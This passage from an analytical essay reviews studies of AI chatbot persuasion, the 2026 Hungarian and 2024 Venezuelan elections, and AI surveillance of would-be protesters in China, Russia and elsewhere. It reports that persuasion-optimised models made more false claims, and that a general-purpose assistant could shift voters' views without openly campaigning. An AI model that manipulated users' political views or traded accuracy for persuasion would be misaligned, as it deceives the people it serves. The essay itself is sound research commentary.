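Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model built with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points. They achieved a larger gain by training a second model to predict which reply would shift the listener's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because a small open model can be this persuasive, a government can't monopolise this kind of persuasion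 by controlling the largest models, and a company can't prevent it by restricting its own.

The more persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to supply information, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts did no better than one told to supply real ones. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

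In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. This is probably the most worrying finding for accountability, because a government that has governed badly should be at a disadvantage, with fewer true things to say in its favour. If false claims work about as well, that disadvantage mostly disappears, at least until someone corrects them. Sceptical voters also need to discount what a biased source tells them if they are to limit how often it can persuade them, and these participants gave little sign of doing that.

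None of these studies tested a government defending its own record to the people affected by it. Someone who has waited nine months for an operation might be harder to persuade about hospitals than a survey participant with no strong view on the voting age.

### From opinions to actions

A government needs its supporters to vote as well as agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, after talking to an AI. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign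 in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

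These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to act. The second experiment tested only eight strategies, all fairly effective, and could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But the results do mean that ranking methods by how much they change attitudes is a poor guide to which ones would get people to vote.

Attitudes moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where supporters who talked to an AI on their own candidate's side became about two points more likely to say they would vote. The effect was larger among those who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada, they found no significant overall effect on turnout. For an incumbent, using AI to mobilise lukewarm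 supporters may be more realistic than using it to convert opponents, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of AI's persuasive effect disappears within months. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the contest with expert humans again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policies, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

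Participants in that contest could also donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. When participants received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The evidence that AI has a lasting effect on candidate preference is weaker. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted in the United States after a month or more, based on whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they began. A simpler test, comparing the groups that had talked with pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs, found that about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reasonably point out that an experiment of this size would often miss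 an effect that had shrunk so much. They still found a gap of 3.0 percentage points in intention to vote for Harris, but none for Trump.

The decay of these effects matters less to a ruling party whose chatbot can reach voters in the last week before the vote. These experiments don't show what happens when someone talks to the same AI every day for a year. The effects might add up, or people might get tired of it.

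### From a conversation to an election result

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. In the contest with experts, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long with a party's chatbot unpaid. Those who would are likely to be interested in politics already, and may well support that party.

It is less clear how wary participants were. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the experiments on candidates, states that people knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement to the research, Lin and colleagues told US participants that the AI was neutral and explained its instructions in a debriefing afterwards. In the contest with experts, people weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A chatbot that openly worked for the government might well be less persuasive than any of the chatbots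 in these experiments. So far there is little evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but that doesn't show how people would respond if they knew the message came from the ruling party.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two large studies of 2025, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore sources they don't want. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

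A hypothetical calculation shows how much these things matter. Suppose a ruling party's AI reaches 20% of voters, the party's vote share among them rises by 3 points, and a third of that gain lasts until polling day. Its overall vote share rises by

$$0.20 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

If all of those votes come from the main rival, the gap between the two parties changes by 0.4 points. That would decide a very close election but not most others. If the rival's AI is equally effective and reaches half as many people, the gain in vote share falls from 0.2 to 0.1 points, and if it reaches just as many, the gain is zero.

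If the AI were instead an assistant that 80% of voters used, and it kept talking to them until polling day so that the effect didn't fade, the party would gain 2.4 points, assuming the same 3-point effect and no opposing AI. That is twelve times as much as before, although the AI is no more persuasive. None of these inputs is an estimate, and the 3 points in particular could be too high or too low. But a government that wanted to use AI to stay in power would probably gain more from controlling a popular assistant, and keeping rivals off it, than from building a more persuasive chatbot.

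### The dispute over real elections

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that fears about AI and elections go beyond the evidence, because persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool. Much of the alarm before the 2024 elections was about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Producing more deepfakes doesn't give people more time to view them or weaken voters' attachment to their party.

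Much of this argument still holds after the newer experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. They also think settled opinions and limited attention, which have always made mass persuasion difficult, may continue to do so.

The experience of 2024 is a weaker guide to conversational AI, however. A deepfake is a single item that a voter may see and forget, whereas a chatbot can answer objections for as long as the voter keeps typing. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so whoever controls a popular chatbot can reach voters without their having to seek out propaganda. Almost anybody can make a deepfake, but rival campaigns can't copy this advantage.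 This seems to be the best reply to sceptics' doubts about reach. It is still an argument about what could happen, and nobody has yet shown that AI conversations changed an election result.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that conversations with everyday, general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views, including a study of chatbots that were not instructed to persuade. An assistant could therefore influence voters without campaigning openly, which would make its influence hard for an election regulator to spot.

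The evidence from actual campaigns is much thinner. Campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One source for this is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, published by Convos. Convos is a vendor with an interest in reporting success, so its claims would need independent evidence that includes a comparable group of voters who received no messages.

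The upcoming US midterm elections in November 2026 could provide better evidence if a campaign randomly chose which voters its AI contacted, then compared them with the rest. Without that comparison, a chatbot's popularity or the winner's margin wouldn't show how much the AI had influenced voters. American voter records show who voted, so researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly. Ballots are secret, so researchers would still have to ask voters to find out whether the AI had changed anyone's choice of candidate.

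## Two governments that lost the vote: Hungary in 2026 and Venezuela in 2024

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 was a rare test of the claim that a government with enough propaganda can win however badly it governs. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years, had the support of most traditional media and filled its campaign with AI-generated video. It lost heavily, and Orbán conceded the same night. In July 2024, Venezuela's government also lost an election, according to tally sheets that the opposition collected, but it stayed in office.

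### What Fidesz controlled

Orbán's Hungary was a leading example of informational autocracy. Pro-government outlets made up more than 80% of the country's traditional media, according to the *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) by Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, and five other civil society groups. Hispán's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, reports that the government received about 43% of news airtime on the state channel M1 and Fidesz another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza, the main opposition party, received about 29%, mostly in a negative tone.

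The state campaigned for Fidesz as well. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes official letters in which Orbán repeated his party's warnings about war. The government also sent political messages to people who had given their contact details when registering for public programmes. Parliament had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025.

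Similar methods had worked before. Péter Krekó, Political Capital's director, says in an interview that in 2022 more than half of voters believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine (Teczár 2026, *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*).

In 2026 Fidesz used AI to repeat the warning. Its best-known video showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from the war, then showed him being captured and executed. Two Fidesz pages posted it on Facebook, where it had about 1.5 million views in a country of 9.5 million people, though some viewers probably saw it twice. A video on Orbán's own page showed Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, taking a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The posts labelled both videos as AI-generated.

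Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included a tax on pets. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that every household received a tabloid about these invented promises, despite a court ruling.

Fidesz's opponents used AI too. *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (Fülöp and Teczár, 2026) describes realistic fake interviews with postal voters, made by an outlet with ties to a smaller opposition party. But Political Capital found that Fidesz and its allies were responsible for the overwhelming majority of the synthetic content.

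### The result

| Party | Domestic list vote | List vote including votes from abroad | Seats (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 55.8% | 53.2% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally | 36.3% | 38.6% | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.9% | 5.6% | 6 |

The two sets of vote shares differ mainly because about 84% of postal voters, who have no registered address in Hungary, chose Fidesz. Early reports also gave Tisza fewer seats than it finally won. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026), published two days after the vote, gave the party nearly 70% of the seats. Tisza then overtook Fidesz in three constituencies when officials counted absentee and embassy votes, and it finished with 71%.

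Hungary's electoral system gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. The system repeatedly helped Fidesz win two-thirds majorities, which it used to rewrite the constitution and fill supervisory bodies with its own appointees. In 2026 the system gave Tisza the same power. Rules like these entrench an incumbent only while it remains the largest party.

### Why Fidesz lost

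Hungarians had plenty of reasons to be dissatisfied, including inflation, falling living standards, corruption and poor public services. Brussels Signal's *What actually happened in the election* (2026) argues that scandal and a fourth year of stagnation would have brought down most Western European governments. Ágnes Urbán, who directs the research group Mérték Media Monitor, told Teczár that forecasts based on economic data had done well, and that researchers may have overestimated the propaganda media "a bit".

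Social Europe's *Orbán's propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* objects that these problems were not new. Fidesz had successfully blamed them on Brussels, migrants and others in three earlier elections. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy alone explains the result, although several years of stagnation may hurt a government more than one year does.

The opposition also had a much stronger candidate. Magyar was a Fidesz insider who broke with the government in 2024, the year of a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man convicted of trying to cover up child abuse. Tisza won 30% in the European election that June. A year later, the pollster Medián found that 53% of Hungarians thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. It also found that 42% expected Tisza to win, while 38% expected Fidesz to.

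Either hardship or a better challenger can defeat a government, even if its propaganda is as good as before. In the earlier example of a controlled news source, the government could win at most 60% of the time. If hardship lowers voters' initial belief that the government is good from 0.3 to 0.2, the limit falls to 40%. If voters also compare the government with a challenger who has a 0.6 chance of being good, the limit falls to about 33%.

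In villages, people also had to discover that their neighbours wanted change. Local Fidesz bosses had power over public-works jobs and businesses, so opposition voters kept quiet. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, argues that this changed once Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary homes. He thinks Orbán mostly kept his base and lost because previously passive citizens turned out in huge numbers. The totals partly support him. Turnout reached a record 79.56%, but Fidesz's vote also fell, from 2.8 million in 2022 to a little over 2.4 million.

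### The advertising ban

Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union on 6 October 2025, and Google also stopped that autumn. Both companies blamed the burden of new EU transparency rules. In the first nine months of the year, Fidesz, government agencies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on political advertising in Hungary on the two companies' platforms, 87% of the total.

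Most paid political advertising disappeared under the ban, but some got through. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, reports that Political Capital found 457 political advertisements from Fidesz and two opposition parties on Meta's platforms in the first six weeks of 2026. Fidesz tried to make up for the lost advertising by posting two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms. This didn't work very well, since Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions and Orbán's drew 2.8 million.

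Urbán thinks the ban's importance is hard to overestimate, because Fidesz still had the money but could no longer spend it as effectively. Krekó agrees that the ban mattered but is less sure that more advertising would have worked. In 2024 Fidesz had spent more on online advertisements than anyone else in Europe, and still did worse than it expected. Magyar was already ahead of Orbán in June 2025, months before the ban began, so the ban doesn't explain how he first took the lead, but it may have made that lead harder to reverse.

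This was an unusual check on a government, because two American companies had withdrawn a service for their own reasons and either could bring it back.

### Warnings and independent media

Magyar used leaks and his knowledge of Fidesz's communications operation to warn of smears before they appeared. Political Capital compares this to psychological inoculation, in which seeing a weakened version of a misleading message helps people resist the real one. It suggests that early warnings may have discouraged some pro-government media from making full use of an alleged sex video involving two leading Tisza figures. Earlier research supports inoculation in general, but nobody measured how many votes it affected in Hungary.

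Journalists and security experts gave similar warnings about Russian interference. It is hard to know how much the warnings helped, because the operations may have been too weak to matter. Fülöp and Teczár, who work for the fact-checking site Lakmusz, examined several campaigns that researchers had attributed to a Russian group. The stories were so far-fetched that even pro-government media ignored them, and the advertisements promoting them reached at most 100,000 users.

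Warnings could reach Hungarian voters because the country's independent media, mostly online, had built a large audience despite years of government pressure. Shortly before the vote, the investigative site Direkt36 published a 90-minute interview with a former police captain. He described how domestic intelligence had tried to recruit moles in Tisza and had used an anti-child-pornography unit to investigate two of the party's IT specialists on spurious grounds. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, one honest outlet is enough to inform voters if it reaches all of them. Fidesz had captured most of the press, but several honest outlets remained, so we can't infer from this election how voters would behave if there were none.

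### Saturation and the AI videos

Fidesz's warnings about war seem to have stopped persuading people who didn't already support the party. In surveys by the research institute Policy Solutions, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. In Political Capital's polling, 78% of government supporters accepted the claim that Ukraine and Western powers were trying to drag Hungary into the war, but 62% of the whole population rejected it. Urbán thinks fear can't keep rising forever, and the war in Ukraine was already four years old.

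Political Capital also asked about AI in a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March. Of the social media users, 73% said they had seen manipulative AI-generated political content. Among people who had encountered deepfakes, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real and 37% had at some point believed a fake. Of all respondents, 90% considered using such material in politics entirely unacceptable.

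Krekó and colleagues consider this disapproval a key reason the AI campaign had so little success. But people can disapprove of a video and still find it frightening. Fülöp and Teczár think the war videos worked this way, since viewers could easily tell that they were AI but remembered the images for some time. Disapproval doesn't necessarily lose a party votes either. In an earlier survey, reported in Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025), 69% of Fidesz's own voters agreed that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud.

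The exposure figure also depends on people noticing what they saw, so it would miss anyone who was completely fooled. It was higher among Tisza supporters, at 88%, perhaps because they were more willing to call a Fidesz video manipulative.

### A party that believed its own polls

Telex's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026) recounts that many Fidesz candidates were surprised to lose their seats. Friendly pollsters had kept reporting large leads for the party. Daily News Hungary's *Extensive secret poll indicates PM Orbán may win in 2026 again* describes a huge survey that Orbán appeared to believe. The survey projected that Fidesz would win 66 of the 106 constituencies, but the party won 10.

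The case resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that accurate information was publicly available. Independent pollsters had published Tisza leads for months, and the ruling camp ridiculed them. Better data from AI would have done little for leaders who dismissed any result they disliked. If Fidesz had believed the independent polls, it might have found a better message or used its two-thirds majority to change the election rules again.

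### What one defeat can show

The election refutes the strongest version of the claim, since a government with most of the traditional media, state money and plenty of AI-generated propaganda still lost. We can't tell whether the propaganda helped Fidesz, because nobody can observe the same election without it. Without it, Fidesz might have won 30% instead of 38.6%, or it might have done better, if Urbán is right that seeing propaganda pushed other people, especially the young, into political activity. Fülöp and Teczár say it can't be proved empirically that the success or failure of disinformation decided an election.

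One loss is also consistent with the theory, since the government in the earlier example loses four elections in ten even with the best possible propaganda.

These explanations need some caution because they were mostly put together after the result, when it was easy to find reasons for it. Several also come from the same people. Krekó directs Political Capital, co-wrote the article on AI campaigning and gave one of the interviews, so these sources do not independently confirm one another.

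Hungary is a particularly weak test of conversational AI, the kind that did best in the persuasion experiments. Fidesz mostly used video and images, which can't hold a conversation with a voter. It also didn't control an AI assistant that millions of Hungarians consulted about other things.

### Venezuela, where the loser stayed

Orbán could have refused to concede, but several things made conceding easier. Party delegates sat in many polling stations, international observers assessed almost all the counts they saw positively, and preliminary results came quickly. He lost by a very large margin. He had also lost office in 2002 and returned eight years later, so he had reason to think defeat would not end his career. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, and within weeks his government had ended the state of emergency that let the executive rule by decree.

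Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president since 2013, had much more to fear from leaving office. The United States had indicted him on drug-trafficking charges in 2020 and offered a reward for his capture. Before the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the authorities barred the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from standing. Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, ran in her place.

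Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can take a copy. The opposition organised volunteers across the country to collect these copies and posted scans of them online. The published sheets, covering more than 80% of the machines, gave González about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%. The electoral council, which the government controlled, declared that Maduro had won with just over 51%, later revised to just under 52%. It never published results by polling station, which would have let anyone compare the two counts. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observers in the country, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

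So Venezuelans had learned how the government performed, judged it and voted against it, and they had unusually good evidence of the result, but Maduro stayed in power. The supreme court endorsed his claim of victory, and the military leadership declared its loyalty to him. Security forces and armed groups allied with the government suppressed the protests that followed. About two dozen people died, and the authorities reported more than 2,000 arrests. González fled to Spain in September after a court issued a warrant for his arrest, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

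To stay in power at that point, Maduro needed soldiers and police to keep obeying him and enough protesters to go home. He no longer needed voters to believe him, so better propaganda would have helped him little.

Maduro lost the 2024 vote but stayed in power until American forces captured him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face trial. González still did not take office. Maduro's government initially survived under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president with the support of the same supreme court and armed forces.

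## Surveillance, censorship and the prevention of protest

Maduro's government had to suppress protests that had already begun. Preventing protests is safer for a ruler, because nobody knows in advance how soldiers will treat a crowd.

### Why protest can erupt suddenly

People who dislike their government often hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and in 1991 he used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Citizens could see that their neighbours obeyed, but not what they thought, so many who wanted change believed that few others did.

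In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how one person's protest can grow into a mass protest. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before she joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

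If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still protests, but nobody joins because everybody else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, and an opinion poll would find almost no difference between the two groups.

Police can therefore prevent the original protest by detaining only the person with threshold 0. Detaining the person with threshold 50 instead would still leave a protest of 50 people. Censors could limit the protest to one person without an arrest, by keeping the person with threshold 1 from hearing about the lone protester.

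Most real protests are less fragile than this, because several people are willing to go first. Suppose ten people have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90. To prevent a protest, the police have to detain all ten, because missing even one would set off a protest of 91. If they have an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they will find all ten 11% of the time. If the chance rises to 99%, they will find all ten 90% of the time. A moderate improvement in identifying organisers could therefore prevent many more protests.

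### Where AI enters

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how citizens don't know how many others share their anger, which makes it hard to coordinate, while rulers don't know which citizens are angry. The internet and mobile phones helped citizens learn how others felt, but they also left digital records that governments can search. AI could help rulers search those records while censorship keeps citizens from learning about one another.

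Governments used to need many people to monitor their citizens. Xu points out that surveillance by human agents, as practised by the Stasi in East Germany, damages social trust and creates a large bureaucracy that might threaten the dictator. A government with software that can read every message in a city needs far fewer informers, and a language model might also detect a call to protest that avoids the obvious keywords.

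*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites research showing that Chinese censors leave much online criticism of the government alone and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. Thousands of party and police workers originally did most of this by hand. Machine-learning systems now assist and sometimes replace them, which makes censorship cheaper and harder to notice.

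Censorship that is hard to notice has an advantage, because obvious censorship can backfire. Karpa and colleagues describe how the Chinese government blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Some users installed software to get round the block and then came across other banned material. In Saudi Arabia, activists who had been imprisoned criticised the government less after their release, but their arrests led more people to search for their names and made their followers more hostile to it.

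Once a government has identified its opponents, it can punish them in ways that attract little attention. In China, according to Xu, when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, a system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela circulated through the bureaucracy a simple program called Maisanta, which listed several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. Research that Xu cites found that the listed voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These voters had revealed themselves by taking part in an official process, but AI might let a government compile a similar list from messages, contacts and movements, and use it to decide who gets favours as well as who loses a job.

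### Surveillance and repression in Chinese counties

Xu theorises that better surveillance leads a government to arrest more people and spend less on the public. If officials can't tell a committed organiser from a mildly dissatisfied neighbour, they have to keep the whole district content, for instance by paying for welfare and hospitals. Once they can tell the two apart, it is cheaper to detain the organiser.

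Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. AI came later still, so the results mostly concern digital surveillance with little or no AI.

By 2005, about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had completed the first phase, and about 280 had not. Xu used records from 1994 to 2007 to compare how spending changed in the two groups' counties. Counties with completed systems spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the trend elsewhere would predict. The increase was 3.6% in a different model that adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower bounds.

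For the camera phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which is incomplete but has 4,531 usable records of detentions between 2006 and 2017. The 660 counties that piloted the cameras each detained about 0.1 more activists a year, when the average for all counties was 0.13. This is a large proportional increase, but only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties.

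Compared with what the trend in other counties would predict, the average county with a completed first-phase system spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly. The total shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so paying for more policing can't fully explain it.

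In selectorate theory, rulers provide public goods because they need many supporters. Xu's results suggest that rulers also provide them because they don't know whom to arrest. Surveillance that identifies opponents could therefore reduce citizens' influence over the government, even if rulers still needed as many supporters.

However, Xu measured repression, not the protests it was meant to prevent. By 2017, pilot and non-pilot counties again had similar numbers of detentions. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that citizens may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

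### Facial recognition and later unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied unrest directly, combining nearly three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 local events from 2014 to 2020 that an automated database had extracted from news reports. The contracts included 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

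When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather equally favourable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

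Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. When the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures with an average stock of police AI, and by about 0.69, or a quarter less, in those with a stock one standard deviation above average. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. This suggests that recognising people does more to limit unrest than filming them.

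No one controlled the weather, but the police chose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that neither past unrest nor local leaders' career incentives explained the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. But the main estimate is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions it is significant only at the 10% level. Prefectures with a lot of AI might also have been better at keeping unrest out of the news, although the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive events.

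This is probably the best evidence so far that AI helps an autocracy prevent unrest, but reducing the weather's effect on protest by a quarter is much less than reducing all protest by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The study also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can then buy tools that Chinese police paid to develop.

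Surveillance might lose some of its effect as people get used to it. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that constant monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch one another. They say this effect weakens as people reassess the risk of disobeying. If the same is true of political activity, it could help protest organisers.

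### The false-alarm problem

Organisers are rare, so even a very accurate test for them will mostly flag other people. Take a country with 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organisers. Suppose an AI system correctly flags 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 990 + 99{,}990 = 100{,}980$$

Only 990 of the roughly 101,000 people flagged, about 1%, are organisers. A court that required proof of guilt could not convict anyone based on this list alone.

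Suppose a secret police force is looking for 1,000 protest organisers among 10 million people, using an AI system that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. The system would miss only ten organisers and narrow the search from one organiser in 10,000 people to about one in 100. A second test of the same accuracy, based on unrelated evidence, would leave about 1,980 people, about half of them organisers. If the second test relies on the same evidence as the first, it may repeat the same mistakes.

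A regime that doesn't care about punishing innocent people may skip the second test. It could stop all 101,000 people flagged by the first test from travelling to the capital during the week of a sensitive anniversary. This would still deter people from organising, because an organiser would have a 99% chance of being punished and anyone else only a 1% chance. When police arrest people at random, staying out of politics doesn't lower a person's risk of arrest.

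False alarms can still harm the regime. If 2% of the innocent people it punished became organisers in response, it would face about 2,000 new organisers, twice as many as it started with. Mild or hidden punishments reduce this danger, which gives the regime a reason to cancel someone's ticket rather than imprison them.

### What the ruler still cannot see

Fear makes AI surveillance less informative, because people who expect punishment change what they write. Suppose 20% of a city's residents oppose the government. Before a crackdown, 60% of opponents and 5% of supporters complain online about prices, so 16% of residents complain, and three-quarters of them are opponents. After the crackdown, only 6% of opponents and 3% of supporters complain, so 3.6% of residents complain, and only a third of them are opponents.

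Nobody has changed their mind, but a ruler who measures discontent by counting complaints would think it had fallen by more than three-quarters. An AI system trained on the new posts would have little to distinguish opponents from supporters, and more posts of the same kind wouldn't help. Censorship makes this problem worse if it removes the most informative posts before anyone analyses them.

Karpa and colleagues note that censorship can also leave the central government dependent for information on regional officials and the security services, who may use that position to pursue their own aims. This is one reason for a government to tolerate complaints about potholes and corrupt mayors while deleting calls to protest. According to Xu, a government can also keep information flowing by repressing people less visibly, so that others don't learn to hide their views.

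Some researchers are more optimistic about how much rulers could benefit. The work Putkaradze cites on a "digital dictator's dilemma" treats AI and internet control as a source of objective information for rulers. Subordinates may hide a bad harvest to protect their careers, but a satellite can measure the wheat fields directly, and subordinates would have less reason to hide the harvest if they knew the ruler could already see it.

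This argument is stronger for harvests than for opinions. Officials may be unable to hide an empty grain store from a satellite, but no sensor can directly measure whether a quiet citizen would join a protest of 10,000 people. Records of where people go and whom they meet are harder to fake than public posts, but they are only indirect evidence of what people want.

Automated surveillance still depends on subordinates to install the sensors, label the data and act on the results. If a police chief's promotion depends on how many threats his system finds, he has a reason to set it to find many. AI might therefore help a ruler stop gatherings without his learning why people wanted to gather, and he could go on making the decisions that anger them.

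### Systems in use under different governments

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments or their partners have deployed. They gathered most of their evidence in July and August 2025, from audits, procurement notices, leaked material and investigative reporting.

| System | Where and for what | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | Number-plate recognition in over 6,000 US cities | Private owners hold the data; police give vague reasons for searches |
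| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects, 13 British police forces | Operators have wide discretion and no consistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud, Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch and non-Western applicants more often |
| Lavender | Identifying militants, Israeli military in Gaza | 10% identification error; very brief human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing, Xinjiang | Combines medical, biometric, location and other data; targets Uyghurs |
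| Sfera | Paying by face, Moscow metro | Police use it to detain protesters; the law exempts security agencies |

Sfera is the clearest case of a government using one of these systems against protest. The authorities presented it as a modern way to pay for the metro. By 2022, according to a report cited by Sania and colleagues, police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for protesting. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

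The systems that selected people for detention in Xinjiang didn't need to be very sophisticated. Advanced cameras and sensors collected the data, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom to detain.

Human checks were often weak. Investigative reports on Lavender describe analysts who, to meet performance standards, spent about 20 seconds on each target and confirmed only that it was a man. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and its own directives.

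Sania and colleagues expected democracies and autocracies to differ in whether their systems had features that help authoritarian control, but they found these features in both. They also found that a system can escape oversight because nobody is fully in charge of it. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments run Flock's cameras separately, so responsibility for misuse is unclear, and Flock can't detect when a user abuses the system. Federal agencies have got round state laws on number-plate data through informal sharing with local police. No single authority could shut the network down. Centralised systems such as Sfera escape oversight more simply, because the executive that controls them can exempt them from the rules.

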